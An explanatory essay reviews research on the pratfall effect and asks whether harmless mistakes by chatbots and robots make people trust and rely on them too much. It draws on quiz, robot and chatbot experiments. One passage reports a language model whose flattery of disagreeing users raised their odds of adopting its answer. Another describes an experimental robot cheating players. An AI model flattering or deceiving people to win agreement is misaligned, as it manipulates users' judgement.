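# Do endearing mistakes make people trust conversational machines more than they should?

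## When do people trust a conversational machine too much?

Conversational machines are programs and robots that people talk or write to in ordinary language, such as the chatbot ChatGPT, a voice assistant in a kitchen, or a robot at a reception desk. Their makers usually give them a friendly manner, and since the 1990s psychologists and engineers have studied how that manner affects what people feel about a machine and how much they believe it. A small part of this research concerns mistakes. People sometimes like a competent person better after a minor blunder (psychologists call this the pratfall effect), and some experiments suggest the same is true of machines. If so, an endearing mistake could lead people to believe a machine more than its accuracy warrants.

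Suppose a woman writing a pub quiz asks a chatbot which South American country is second to Brazil in plant biodiversity. It replies "Columbia", then "Colombia, sorry." She smiles and asks which non-primate animals were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. The chatbot says Asian elephants, and she writes that down, but the right answer is bottlenose dolphins. The woman and the typo are imaginary, but both questions and the elephant answer come from an experiment described in *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), in which the researchers had a chatbot give the wrong answer half the time.

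The typo may not be why she wrote down the chatbot's answer about elephants. She might have done so anyway, since the answer sounds plausible and looking it up takes a minute. Blaming the typo would require evidence that it changed how she felt about the chatbot, and that the feeling changed what she did.

### What people feel and what they do

Likeability is how pleasant people find a machine, and researchers usually measure it by asking them. Lee and See's 2004 review *Trust in automation*, which researchers still quote, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Most experiments measure trust with a questionnaire too, so in practice it means a person's stated belief that the machine will perform well or has good intentions. Reliance is behaviour, such as taking the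 machine's answer, following its advice or doing what it asks. Vigilance is the effort a person puts into noticing and checking possible errors.

Lee and See treat trust as an attitude shaped by beliefs about a machine. That attitude shapes an intention, which becomes an action if circumstances allow. People's actions therefore don't always reflect their trust. An operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to switch it on, or prefer to steer manually. Someone who doubts a chatbot may still use its answer because they have a deadline in ten minutes.

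People can like a machine and still think it is wrong. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments. In one, participants rated assistants that conversed with them as more likeable than bare hints of the form "the correct answer is A", but also as more likely to be mistaken. In another, participants' ratings differed more sharply from their actions. Students discussed reasoning questions with an assistant that argued for the wrong answer on the first four, and they learned the correct answer after each conversation. They ended up rating its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them switched to its answer on the fifth question. The assistant was right on that question for about half of them, so not all of those who switched were misled. The students also had so little confidence in their own first answers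 that chance alone would have moved some 40% of them. Even so, 61% is a high rate of switching to the answer of an assistant with that record.

How much people say they trust a machine may be a poor guide to how much they rely on it. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies of automation that measured both and found that the average correlation across people was quite low. In a US Army experiment, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) found that aviators' trust ratings did not predict how much they used the automation in a simulator, though with seventeen aviators the study could easily have missed a modest relationship. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) describes interviews with students who said they had little trust in AI, citing its made-up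 facts and weak mathematics, but relied on it heavily, apparently because asking a machine is socially easier than asking an expert.

The best evidence that trust ratings track reliance comes from people using a language model's advice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of .425 between participants' trust scores and their tendency to follow the AI's recommendation. That is respectable for a questionnaire, but it leaves about 82% of the variation in behaviour unexplained. Trust ratings therefore carry some information about reliance, more in some settings than in others, but neither is a dependable guide to the other.

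Trust and dependence respond differently to changes in a machine's reliability. In the experiments that Patton and Wickens reviewed, making automation more reliable raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, however, participants' dependence rose and fell with the system's reliability, while their trust ratings did not change. One possible reason is that these participants answered before seeing the system's advice, which may have led them to judge the advice against their own performance.

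Vigilance should also be measured separately. Lee and See mention an experiment in which people with a strong general tendency to trust automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while the others caught 18.7%, the opposite of what one would expect. For chatbots, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) used a language model to classify 368,644 replies that users wrote after a chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of these replies, the user asked for evidence or disputed the answer. The logs do not show whether users checked elsewhere, so the absence of a challenge in the chat is only weak evidence that they failed to check.

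### Two error rates

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. People overtrust a machine when they trust it more than its abilities justify. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, for example, relied on a navigation system that had failed, and let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Distrust is too little trust for what the machine can do, and Lee and See's example is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

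Trust that matches a chatbot's average accuracy is of limited use. If the chatbot is right nine times in ten and the quiz writer believes exactly that, her trust is perfectly calibrated, but she still can't tell whether its answer about elephants is right. For that she would need what Lee and See call specificity, trust that varies with the particular function and moment. More recently, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a survey of 22 experiments on AI advice, adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that includes this requirement: the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect and to act on the difference.

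Two rates describe how someone fails at this:

- Overreliance = P(accept | wrong), the share of the machine's wrong answers that the person accepts.
- Underreliance = P(reject | right), the share of its right answers that the person rejects.

Liking a machine could increase overreliance in two ways. It could make people more willing to accept anything the machine produces, or make them worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

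Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, and a user accepts 95% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones. The odds of acceptance are then 19 to 1 for a right answer and 1 to 1 for a wrong one. If the user grows fond of the chatbot and this doubles both odds, the user accepts about 97% of the right answers and 67% of the wrong ones, so accepted errors rise from 5 to 6.7. The user's ability to discriminate, measured as the ratio between the two odds, stays at 19. If fondness doubles the odds only for wrong answers, as it might if the user stopped reading closely, accepted errors still rise to 6.7, but the ratio falls to 9.5.

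| | Wrong answers accepted (of 10) | Right answers rejected (of 90) | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5.0 | 4.5 | 19 |
| Accepts more of everything | 6.7 | 2.3 | 19 |
| Discriminates less well | 6.7 | 4.5 | 9.5 |

An experimenter who counted only accepted errors could not tell the last two rows apart, but their consequences differ. The user who accepts more of everything makes slightly fewer bad decisions overall than before (9.0 against 9.5), because she also rejects fewer good answers. Whether she is better off depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In a pub quiz the two are about equally bad, but with a drug dose, accepting a wrong answer could be far worse than needlessly checking a correct one.

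A doubling of the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer is a realistic effect size. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people one standard deviation higher in trust of chatbots had about 1.7 times the odds of agreeing with a right answer and 2.0 times the odds of agreeing with a wrong one. The estimates for a warm conversational style were similar, though less certain for right answers. Both trust and warmth therefore seem to be associated with accepting more answers, whether right or wrong. However, participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the task, so agreeing with the chatbot may have influenced their stated trust as well as the other way round.

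In the last experiment by Jones and colleagues, an adviser, either another participant or the language model GPT-5, argued against each person's first answer to a final question. People switched to a human adviser's answer 65% of the time when it was right and 33% when it was wrong. With GPT-5, the figures were 78% and 63%. Underreliance (rejecting right answers) therefore fell by 13 points, while overreliance (accepting wrong ones) nearly doubled. The odds of switching to a right answer were about 3.8 times the odds of switching to a wrong one with human advisers, but only 2.1 times with GPT-5. This hints that people were also worse at telling GPT-5's right answers from its wrong ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants found GPT-5 more likeable than the human advisers, but this doesn't show that likeability caused the overreliance, because GPT-5's messages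 were also about four times as long and used much more mathematics.

Few experiments report enough to make this comparison. Of the 22 that Raees and Papangelis surveyed, 16 reported the accuracy of people's final decisions, 13 measured overreliance and only 8 measured underreliance. Accuracy alone can hide overreliance. In the example, someone who accepted all 100 answers would make 10 bad decisions, compared with 9.5 for the discerning user.

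The rates also depend on which cases a researcher counts. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. If the quiz writer had believed in the elephants all along, a simple count would include her as a case of overreliance. The stricter count would reasonably exclude her, because the chatbot did not change her mind. Percentages from studies with different counting rules are not comparable.

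### Why a machine's manner might matter

A typo might affect how people judge a computer because they treat computers socially. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and colleagues at Stanford University argued that people apply social rules, such as politeness, to computers even though they know computers have no feelings. This idea is usually called "computers are social actors". In an example from that research cited by Lee and See, dominant users tended to prefer software that worded its advice as "You should definitely do this", while submissive users tended to prefer "Perhaps you should do this". Knowing that the adviser is a machine seems to do little to prevent such responses. In the GPT-5 experiment by Jones and colleagues, 94% of the people who had talked to the model recognised it as an AI.

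Social psychologists hold that people judge each other mainly on warmth, or how friendly and well-meaning someone seems, and competence, or how able they seem. People readily attribute both to chatbots. In a study by Yazan and colleagues, participants rated the warmth of a chatbot with a plain, neutral style at 4.78 out of 7 on average, already above the midpoint. Emojis and friendly phrases raised the average to 5.66.

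Competence and warmth correspond roughly to two of the three grounds for trust that Lee and See distinguish. These are ability and benevolence, the sense that an agent's purposes agree with one's own. (The third is integrity, meaning adherence to acceptable principles.) A corrected typo could make the chatbot seem slightly less competent and slightly warmer. But only ability matters when the question is whether elephants or dolphins came first, and a spelling mistake is hardly evidence about that ability either way. If the quiz writer trusts the chatbot more because it seems nice, she does so for a reason that has no bearing on the answer. Such trust may also be slow to fade. Lee and See cite research on close relationships in which trust based on a partner's motives proved less fragile than trust based on reliable performance.

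### From a slip to an accepted error

The typo is at fault only if four things happen in turn. It must make the quiz writer like the chatbot more. Liking it must make her trust its answers more, though she might just as easily become fond of it and still consider it scatterbrained. Her trust must lead her to check less. And the check she skips must be one that would have caught the error, which a glance at another page with the same mistake would not. A study may support one of these links but provide no evidence for the other three, and no single experiment seems to have followed people through all four.

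Chains of this kind weaken quickly. If each of the four links were a correlation of 0.4, close to the one between trust and following advice in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, and nothing else connected the slip to the accepted error, the correlation between those two would be 0.4⁴, or about 0.03. An experiment would need thousands of participants to detect it.

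However, a person might go along with a pleasant chatbot out of something like politeness, without trusting it any more than before. Jones and colleagues found that when a language model's first message flattered people who disagreed with it, the odds that they came round to its answer were about 2.5 times as high, even after accounting for how they had opened the conversation. The researchers did not assign the flattery at random, so the model may have flattered people more often when they were already coming round to its answer.

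## Why can a mistake make a person more likeable?

The first experiment on endearing mistakes also involved a quiz. *The effect of a pratfall on increasing interpersonal attractiveness* (Aronson, Willerman and Floyd, 1966) tested whether a clumsy accident could make an able person better liked. Male students at the University of Minnesota listened to tapes of an actor posing as a contestant for *College Bowl*, an American quiz programme. On some tapes he answered 92% of the difficult questions correctly and then described a high-school career full of successes, academic and otherwise. On others he answered 30% correctly and described average grades and little involvement in school activities. Some tapes of each kind ended with him spilling a cup of coffee and apologising.

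Each student therefore heard one of four kinds of tape, in which either an able or a mediocre contestant did or did not spill coffee. The students found the able man more attractive if he spilled it, but tended to find the mediocre man less attractive if he did. The effect of the accident depended on what the listeners already thought of the man, so it can't be explained by a general fondness for clumsy people or a general dislike of them, either of which would have moved both men's ratings in the same direction.

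However, the able contestant had also been a star at school, so listeners may have warmed to him after the spill because he was enviable rather than because he was accurate. A chatbot can match his score of 92%, but it has no school career for people to envy.

### Later experiments

Helmreich, Aronson and LeFan (1970) found in *To err is humanizing sometimes* that whether a blunder made a competent person more likeable depended on the observer's self-esteem. Observers with average self-esteem liked the competent person better after a blunder, but those with high or low self-esteem preferred the competent person who had not blundered.

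Other experimenters soon found more exceptions. Deaux (1972), in *To err is humanizing: But sex makes a difference*, found that the effect was stronger in men than in women, a problem for the original finding, which came only from male listeners. Kiesler and Goldberg (1968) told observers that they were extremely similar to the person they were judging. The more similar observers thought they were to the blunderer, the more harshly they judged the blunder, and this could happen even when the blunderer was highly able.

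Mettee and Wilkins (1972), in *When similarity "hurts"*, varied how serious the blunder seemed. In the minor version, listeners heard a cup spill and the man react with anguish. In the major version, the interviewer also turned hostile, and the man apologised profusely. After the minor blunder, liking for the able man fell, but not significantly, and respect for him fell slightly. After the major blunder, listeners liked him significantly more. They liked the less able man less after either blunder, and the drop was larger after the major one.

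In a doctoral dissertation, *Competence and transcendence in interpersonal attraction*, Jones (1987) found a pattern that contradicts the 1966 result, in which a blunder made the outstanding contestant more likeable and the weak one less so. He presented incompetent, competent and superior contestants in a College Bowl task. A blunder, in this case a mishap with a computer, raised ratings of liking, respect and admiration for the incompetent and competent contestants but not for the superior ones. Jones also tested the opposite of a blunder, a flash of unusual insight, and it raised liking for the same two groups. Perhaps people already liked the superior contestants too much for their ratings to rise further, but that would not explain why a blunder helped the incompetent ones.

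There seems to be no preregistered direct replication of the 1966 experiment (one with an analysis plan published beforehand). *Does incidental pride increase competency evaluation of others who appear careless?* (Saito, Motoki and colleagues, 2019) provides a partial test, though it mainly examined how pride affects people's judgement of others. In the study, 79 students at Tohoku University in Japan read about three people, each introduced as "such a smart person". One carelessly knocked over a cup and spilled coffee on the floor, which the researchers counted as a small blunder. Another did the same but spilled the coffee all over himself, a big blunder. The third was also covered in coffee, but only because someone had bumped into him, so he had made no blunder. Averaged over ratings of warmth, competence and attractiveness, the person who made the small blunder scored 4.83 out of 7,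 the one who made no blunder 4.59 and the one who made the big blunder 4.37.

The small blunder's advantage over no blunder was statistically significant, but only about a fifth of a standard deviation. An experiment that showed each person only one of the two descriptions would need roughly 350 people per description to have a good chance of detecting a difference that size. Another weakness is that every student rated the three people in the same order, with the small blunder first. None of the three was mediocre, so the study could not test the other half of the original finding. The blunder that students rated worst, spilling coffee over oneself, is the example of a pratfall that Saito and colleagues use to introduce the effect. They conclude that they did not completely confirm the effect. They later ran two larger, preregistered studies online, but report blunder results only for the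 first, small study.

Together, these experiments make it credible that a blunder sometimes makes an able person more likeable. They don't show that this is a general rule, and they give no reliable estimate of the effect's size.

### Why would a blunder help?

Aronson and colleagues had predicted their result. They reasoned that a superior person may seem superhuman and therefore distant, and that a blunder makes him seem more human. On this account, the more distant a person seems to the observer, the more a blunder should help. A mediocre man does not seem distant, so spilling his coffee only adds to his faults.

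Later researchers proposed that observers were also thinking about themselves. According to social comparison theory, people judge their own abilities partly by comparing themselves with others. Comparing themselves with a brilliant contestant is uncomfortable, and his blunder makes them feel less inferior. If so, the effect should depend on the observer, as Helmreich and colleagues found. Someone with high self-esteem may see the able man as an equal, and a blunder by an equal is a little embarrassing for both. That would also explain why observers were harsher on people who resembled them. The preferences of people with low self-esteem are harder to explain. They should find a brilliant man the most distant and feel the most inferior to him, so under both accounts it seems they should welcome his blunder most. One suggestion is that they expect to be outshone and don't mind it.

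In a 2013 review of how losses affect attention, Yechiam and Hochman suggested a third explanation, that a blunder may make people pay more attention to the person who commits it. They then see the able man's strengths and the mediocre man's weaknesses more clearly. This explanation doesn't rely on warmth or envy. It also predicts the 1966 result, but not Jones's, since closer attention should hardly have helped his incompetent contestants.

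The three accounts have different implications for chatbots. If blunders make people more likeable by reducing distance, a typo could endear a very capable chatbot to its users, much as the spilled coffee endeared the contestant to observers. If blunders work by sparing the observer an unflattering comparison, a typo should matter only to users who measure themselves against the chatbot, such as a translator worried about being replaced. If they work through attention, a typo might make users read the chatbot's next answer more carefully, not less, as one might fear. The experiments on people do not show which account is right.

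### When should a blunder help?

The original experiment suggests three conditions for a mistake to be endearing: the person has already shown competence, the mistake is minor, and it has no bearing on that competence. The evidence for these conditions is uneven.

The 1966 experiment directly tested whether a person must already seem competent for a mistake to make them more likeable. Mettee and Wilkins also found that mistakes only ever made the able man more likeable. Jones's results are the main evidence against this requirement.

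Studies disagree about whether the blunder must be minor. Saito and colleagues found that only the small blunder helped, whereas Mettee and Wilkins found that only the major one did. The results are hard to compare, partly because the two teams meant different things by severity. In Mettee and Wilkins's study, the major blunder differed from the minor one in how angry the interviewer was and how embarrassed the man was, so listeners may have sided with him against a rude interviewer. In the study by Saito and colleagues, the blunders differed in where the coffee landed. Observers lost nothing from the blunder in either study. A chatbot's mistake may well harm its user, for example by wasting an hour of work or leading to a wrong dose, and a mistake like that seems unlikely to make the chatbot more likeable.

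The requirement that the blunder be irrelevant is plausible, but its support comes mostly from outside pratfall research. Jones proposed that blunders peripheral to the skill on show were more likely than central ones to attract people to the blunderer. Studies of mistakes at work fit this idea. In an experiment by Brescoll, Dawson and Uhlmann (2010), whether an employee was described as having made a mistake at work accounted for about a third of the variation in competence ratings that the other factors left unexplained, which is a very large effect for a single mistake. The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, describes research by Thoroughgood's team in which errors generally lowered leaders' ratings, but did most damage to their reputation for the skill involved, whether handling tasks or dealing with people.

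People's typing errors show the same thing on a smaller scale. In *Imperfectly Human*, Bluvstein, Zhao, Barasch and colleagues (2024) review experiments in which readers judged the writers of emails and essays with spelling mistakes to be less competent and less trustworthy. Spelling is part of the competence that an essay displays. But in the studies where errors did harm, they note, the writer never corrected them, while in nearly all of those where errors helped, the person corrected the mistake or at least acknowledged it. (Their own experiments therefore test typos that a chat agent corrects.) The man on the 1966 tape apologised for spilling his coffee. Correcting or acknowledging the mistake may therefore be a fourth condition. Saito and colleagues suspect that its absence explains their weak results, since their smart people spilled coffee and showed no feelings about it.

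### From coffee to chatbots

Spilling coffee has no bearing on how much a man knows about history, but a chatbot's factual error is a failure at the task people use it for. The equivalent for the contestant would have been a wrong answer. The able man did get 8% of the questions wrong, but the experimenters did not test whether those mistakes made him more likeable.

*Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), which treats factual errors as violations of competence, describes an experiment in which a chatbot called Drew had given people false information. When Drew corrected itself, people continued to see it as trustworthy and expert. When a web page or another chatbot made the correction, they revised their beliefs just as much but thought less of Drew. Correcting itself let Drew keep its credibility, whereas the able contestant's accident made people like him more than they would have without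 it.

*Improving of Robotic Virtual Agent's errors that are accepted by reaction* (2023) found that people felt less empathy towards a virtual agent after it made mistakes in managing their schedules, which was its job. This fits the requirement that the blunder be irrelevant to the job. But the experiment had no error-free agent for comparison, so empathy might have fallen anyway as the novelty wore off.

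Even plain clumsiness may be a central failing in a machine. Researchers on human error distinguish slips, in which someone bungles an action they intended correctly, from lapses, in which they forget something, and mistakes, in which they carry out a wrong plan. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026) reports an experiment in which people placed bets on a robot before and after watching a video of it failing in one of these ways. A score of perceived reliability based on the bets fell by 3.4 points after a slip and 2.5 after a lapse. After mistakes it changed much less, from a fall of 1.7 points to a rise of 0.2, depending on the object involved. The evidence that the type of failure mattered was weak once the researchers allowed for the number of tests they had run. Still, the failure most like spilling coffee seems to have done the most damage, presumably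 because a robot that handles objects needs steady hands in a way that a quiz contestant does not. (Some experiments have nevertheless found that people like a faulty robot better, but liking a robot is different from betting on it.)

A chatbot has few opportunities to make a harmless mistake. The contestant could know a lot of history and still be clumsy with a cup, but a chatbot's jokes, spelling and facts all come as text, and a user may take sloppiness in one as a sign of sloppiness in the others. Writing "Columbia" for "Colombia" is probably about as close to spilling coffee as a chatbot can come. The mistake is trivial, the chatbot fixes it at once, and it is little evidence of what the chatbot knows about plants, but a user who cares about geography might still count it as a factual error.

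The quiz writer noticed the misspelling but not the wrong answer about elephants. A mistake can only endear a machine to someone who notices it, and she is unlikely to copy a mistake she has noticed into her quiz. So if endearing mistakes do mislead people, it must be because seeing a harmless mistake makes them more willing to accept a harmful one they haven't noticed.

The human experiments offer almost no evidence on whether a mistake makes people believe someone more, because they measured attraction. Aronson and colleagues did not ask their listeners to take the contestant's word for anything, so the students may have liked the clumsy expert better without believing him any more. To test this, the researchers could have played a further question whose answer the students did not know, and counted how many accepted the contestant's reply with and without the coffee spill.

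A marketing experiment comes a little closer, since it measured what people did. *When blemishing leads to blossoming* (Ein-Gar, Shiv and Tormala, 2012) describes offering students a discounted chocolate bar with several attractive features. Some students also learned that the bar was broken, which they could see through the wrapper. This made students who were distracted by an exam they were about to sit twice as likely to buy it, but made students strolling at leisure half as likely to. A broken bar tastes the same as a whole one, so the flaw was as irrelevant as the coffee, and it helped sales only among people who gave the purchase little thought. Users who skim a chatbot's answers between other tasks may be similarly distracted, although buying a chocolate bar doesn't require them to believe that anything is true.

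## Do people like robots that make mistakes better?

A robot can be clumsy in more ways than a chatbot because it has a body. It can drop things, point the wrong way or freeze for fifteen seconds, and these mistakes don't have to affect the accuracy of what it says. Several research teams have made robots err like this on purpose and asked people what they thought of the robots. Some found that people preferred the faulty robot, but their experiments were small. Others found no preference, or that people preferred the robot that made no mistakes.

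### The Salzburg experiment

The most direct test took place at the University of Salzburg. In *To err is robot*, Mirnig, Stollnberger and colleagues (2017) reasoned about robots much as Aronson had about people. They thought that a robot may seem distant because the media present robots as flawless, and that errors should make it seem more human and therefore more likeable. They also expected errors to make it seem less intelligent.

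The researchers recruited 45 people, mostly students with no experience of robots, to spend about twelve minutes with a NAO, a humanoid robot 58 cm tall. NAO is among the social robots that researchers use most, according to *10 Years of Human-NAO Interaction Research* (Amirova, Rakhymbayeva and colleagues, 2021). The robot stood on a desk and appeared to act on its own, but a researcher behind a bookshelf was controlling it. It first interviewed the participant and asked, for example, why some people are afraid of robots. Then it set ten small tasks with LEGO bricks, such as building a bridge.

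The robot worked perfectly for 24 participants and made eight errors with each of the other 21, four in the interview and four in the LEGO session. Each part began without errors, so everyone saw the robot work properly first. Half of the errors were social norm violations, in which a robot departs from the steps people expect in such an encounter. It fell silent for 15 seconds twice, interrupted an answer after two and a half seconds, and told the participant to throw three blocks on the floor. The other half were technical failures. The robot broke off a question mid-word, repeated another question six times, got stuck on the word "yellow", and kept failing to grasp a piece the participant was holding out. The researchers modelled most of these errors on ones that robots had made unintentionally in earlier studies.

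Participants then rated the robot on five-point scales. The faulty robot scored 4.30 for likeability and the flawless one 3.93, a statistically significant difference (p = .044) of medium size (r = .30). Their intelligence scores were almost the same, 3.33 and 3.23, although everyone who met the faulty robot either reacted visibly to its errors or mentioned them in a later interview. Mirnig and colleagues concluded that they had proved that the pratfall effect exists in human-robot interaction.

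### How firm is the result?

The data are too weak to support that conclusion. The observed difference was 0.37 points, but the averages and standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 0.74. If the true difference is 0.37, or about 0.6 standard deviations, a second experiment of the same size would have only about an even chance of producing a significant result. A reliable test would need about 45 people for each version of the robot. The researchers also compared the two robots on three ratings. The simplest correction for three comparisons lowers the significance threshold from .05 to about .017, and the likeability result does not meet it.

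The result also fits poorly with the idea that errors endear a robot by making it seem more human. If they did, ratings of humanness should have risen along with likeability, but they fell from 2.33 for the flawless robot to 1.97 for the faulty one. This difference was not significant (p = .109) and may well be chance, but it is almost exactly as large as the gain in likeability. One participant told the researchers that it would have been scary if everything had gone smoothly, "because that would be too human-like". The errors seem to have reassured that person by showing that the robot was only a machine, which is close to the reverse of Aronson's account.

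It is also unclear whether participants thought the robot superior to begin with, as the pratfall effect seems to require. When the robot asked them for three properties of robots, 24 gave technical terms such as "mechanical", while only three called robots precise or reliable and three called them intelligent. They rated even the flawless robot's intelligence barely above the midpoint of the scale. If people saw this robot as a mediocre performer, its errors should have made them like it less, as spilling coffee did for the mediocre quiz contestant.

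Perhaps the errors were funny. Smiles and laughter made up 59 of the 224 reactions that the researchers counted in their videos, second only to shifts of gaze. When the researchers asked about the errors, ten participants described them positively, for instance as funny or friendly, and seven negatively, for instance as unpleasant or confusing. A robot that gets stuck on the word "yellow" livens up a session of stacking bricks, and people may like it more for that. But when the robot asked participants to build a face showing their current mood, most built a happy one whichever robot they had met, which counts against this explanation.

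The experiment did not measure trust or reliance. The closest it came was having the faulty robot tell people to throw blocks on the floor. Of the 19 people with usable video, 17 threw them and the other two bent down and placed them there. But the flawless robot asked people to sort the blocks instead, so the experiment can't show whether the errors affected obedience.

### Pointing the wrong way

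An earlier experiment at Bielefeld University gave similar results. In *To Err is Human(-like)* (Salem, Eyssel and colleagues, 2013), a humanoid Honda robot told 62 people where to put nine kitchen items, supposedly to help a friend who was moving house. With one group, the robot only spoke. With another, it also made 21 gestures that matched its words. With the third, 11 of the 21 gestures did not match, so the robot might say "put it up there" while pointing down.

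| | Speech only | Matching gestures | Partly mismatched gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeability (1–5) | 3.69 | 3.92 | 4.36 |
| Humanlikeness (1–5) | 1.98 | 2.15 | 2.55 |
| Wish to live with the robot (1–5) | 2.63 | 2.95 | 3.90 |
| Items not put in the right place | 2.78% | 2.65% | 11.12% |

People found the robot with mismatched gestures significantly more likeable than the one that only spoke. But the speech-only robot did not move, so this comparison mixes the effect of mistakes with the effect of movement. The fair comparison is between the two robots that gestured, whose likeability differed by 0.44 points, again about 0.6 standard deviations. With around twenty people in each group, this difference was not significant. Only the wish to live with the robot came close to significance (p = .05). Two imprecise estimates that agree are stronger evidence than one, but small experiments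 that find no effect are less likely to be published.

Unlike in Salzburg, the faulty robot scored higher on humanness, at least compared with the motionless one. Several participants told the experimenter that it was "cheeky" or "trying to fool" them, so they credited it with intentions. But the ten traits used to measure humanness included "distractible" and "nervous". A robot that keeps pointing the wrong way may well seem distractible, and the higher score would then partly reflect the fault itself.

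The bottom row of the table matters most for the quiz writer. People liked the robot with mismatched gestures best, but it also misled them most. They got about one of the nine items wrong on average, compared with about one item for every four people in the other two groups. The instructions told everyone not to guess and to leave an item on a side table if they had not understood where it belonged, but most of the errors were items put in the wrong place rather than left on the side table.

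Contradictory directions would confuse anyone, whether or not they liked the robot, so this result does not show that liking it misled participants. To separate the effect of liking the robot from the effect of its mistakes, the researchers would have had to make it likeable in one part of the experiment and wrong in another.

Some participants may have blamed themselves for the robot's errors. People in the mismatched group rated their own competence at the task at 4.05 out of 5, compared with 4.67 in the matching group. They had done worse, but the robot had caused the trouble. A participant in Salzburg also reported thinking, when the robot went wrong, "I had made a mistake". People who blame themselves for a machine's errors have less reason to check it next time, though neither experiment followed participants long enough to test this.

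### Rivals and cheats

Ragni and colleagues (2016) had people compete against a robot at reasoning and memory. According to Mirnig and colleagues, people who faced an error-prone robot enjoyed the encounter more than those who faced an error-free one, but rated the robot as less competent, less reliable and less intelligent. They also performed significantly worse themselves.

This looks more like the original pratfall effect than the Salzburg result does, since the errors at least damaged the robot's standing. But people may have enjoyed the game more because they had a chance of winning, rather than because they liked the robot more. It is unclear why they performed worse. They may have tried less hard against a weaker opponent. Copying the robot's wrong answers would be overreliance, but people seem unlikely to take answers from a rival.

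In an experiment by Short and colleagues (2010), a robot named Nico cheated at rock-paper-scissors. In the lecture slides *CS 309 Autonomous Intelligent Robotics*, Hart, one of the experimenters, describes Nico as a "humanoid infant" and the game as 20 rounds long. With some players, Nico announced a different gesture from the one it had made in three of the rounds, while with others it changed the gesture itself. Players tended to take the false announcements for malfunctions and reacted with confusion. They took the changed gestures for deliberate cheating and showed surprise, amusement and occasionally anger.

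Both kinds of cheating made people engage with the robot more, but that doesn't mean they liked it more, and players also rated the games with a cheating robot as less fair and honest. In a later experiment, *Perceived Agency of a Social Norm Violating Robot*, a robot cheated, swore at or insulted its opponents over 30 rounds. The 80 participants reacted strongly to all three, but they spoke more to the robot only after it cheated. These results fit the suggestion that a blunder works by drawing attention, since people who suspect a robot of cheating presumably watch it more closely.

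Some evidence also comes from interviews and observation. In *Exploring Teens as Robot Operators, Users and Witnesses in the Wild*, Björling, Thomas and colleagues (2020) analysed how 62 American teenagers dealt with two simple robots at school. One theme they identified was "imperfection creates connection". But the teenagers knew that a peer was operating the robot, so some of the connection may have been with the operator.

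### Robots that people liked less

Several studies found that people think less of robots that make errors. Brooks, Begum and Yanco (2016) ran an online survey about autonomous robots whose failures affected a person. According to Mirnig and colleagues, respondents rated the failing robot negatively on qualities including how pleasing, competent and trustworthy it was, while those who saw a robot succeed rated it positively. The ratings were less negative if the robot called for human help or tried another approach. In another online survey, by Lee and colleagues (2010), a service robot's mistake sharply lowered people's opinion of both the service and the robot. An apology made them like the robot more and think it more competent, which fits the idea that acknowledging a blunder reduces the harm it does.

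People who judge a failure online are not in the room when it happens, so they may miss whatever is endearing about it. Studies with robots that were physically present did not all find a benefit either. Honig and Oron-Gilad (2018), in *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 52 studies of how people perceive and deal with robot failures. They cite one by Bajones and colleagues in which failures made a robot seem less likeable and less intelligent. In another, by Sarkar and colleagues, people saw a manufacturing robot in much the same way whether or not it was faulty, even though the faulty one displayed a sad face and an explanation whenever it made an error. (The review once lists the Salzburg experiment among those in which failures reduced likeability. This must be a slip, since it later reports the result correctly.)

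Honig and Oron-Gilad also consider the evidence on humanness inconclusive. Errors made a robot seem more human in the Bielefeld experiment, less human in a later experiment led by Salem, and made no significant difference in the Salzburg experiment. These mixed results make it harder to argue that people like robots that make mistakes because the mistakes make them seem more human.

In a more recent experiment by Jorge and colleagues, people worked in a team with an automated system on a simulated house move. When the automation failed, people trusted and liked it less, and their own behaviour towards it became less reliable. *Errors and mistakes in human-robot interactions* (Giuliani, Tian and colleagues, 2026) introduces the collection of research on robot errors that includes this experiment.

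### Did the errors matter to anyone?

The positive results call for caution because, as Honig and Oron-Gilad point out, the errors in those experiments were not critical and mattered little to the participants. The worst outcome in Salzburg was a few bricks on the floor and a slightly longer session, and in Bielefeld it was an eggcup in the wrong drawer of a kitchen that belonged to none of the participants. By contrast, the failures in the survey by Brooks and colleagues affected a person, and the failing system in the simulated house move was supposed to share the work.

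Differences in what was at stake therefore explain much of the disagreement between the studies, but not all of it. In the Bielefeld study, the robot's mismatched gestures interfered with the task, yet people liked it no less. The studies also differ in other ways, such as the type of robot. NAO is by far the most common robot in the research that Honig and Oron-Gilad reviewed, and people may forgive a baby-sized robot for things they would resent in an industrial arm.

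The objection limits what designers can infer from these experiments, but it applies less to the worry about typos. A typo does the reader no harm, so it resembles the errors in Salzburg more than those in the surveys. No one has yet tested whether harmless errors still charm people when the conversation is important to them. Someone asking about a drug dose might find even a trivial mistake alarming.

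The effect might also change as people become familiar with the robot, and both teams warn that it might not last. Participants spent about five minutes with the robot in Bielefeld and twelve in Salzburg, and few had much experience with robots. Someone may be amused the first time a robot repeats a question six times, but a person who works with it every day will probably want it repaired.

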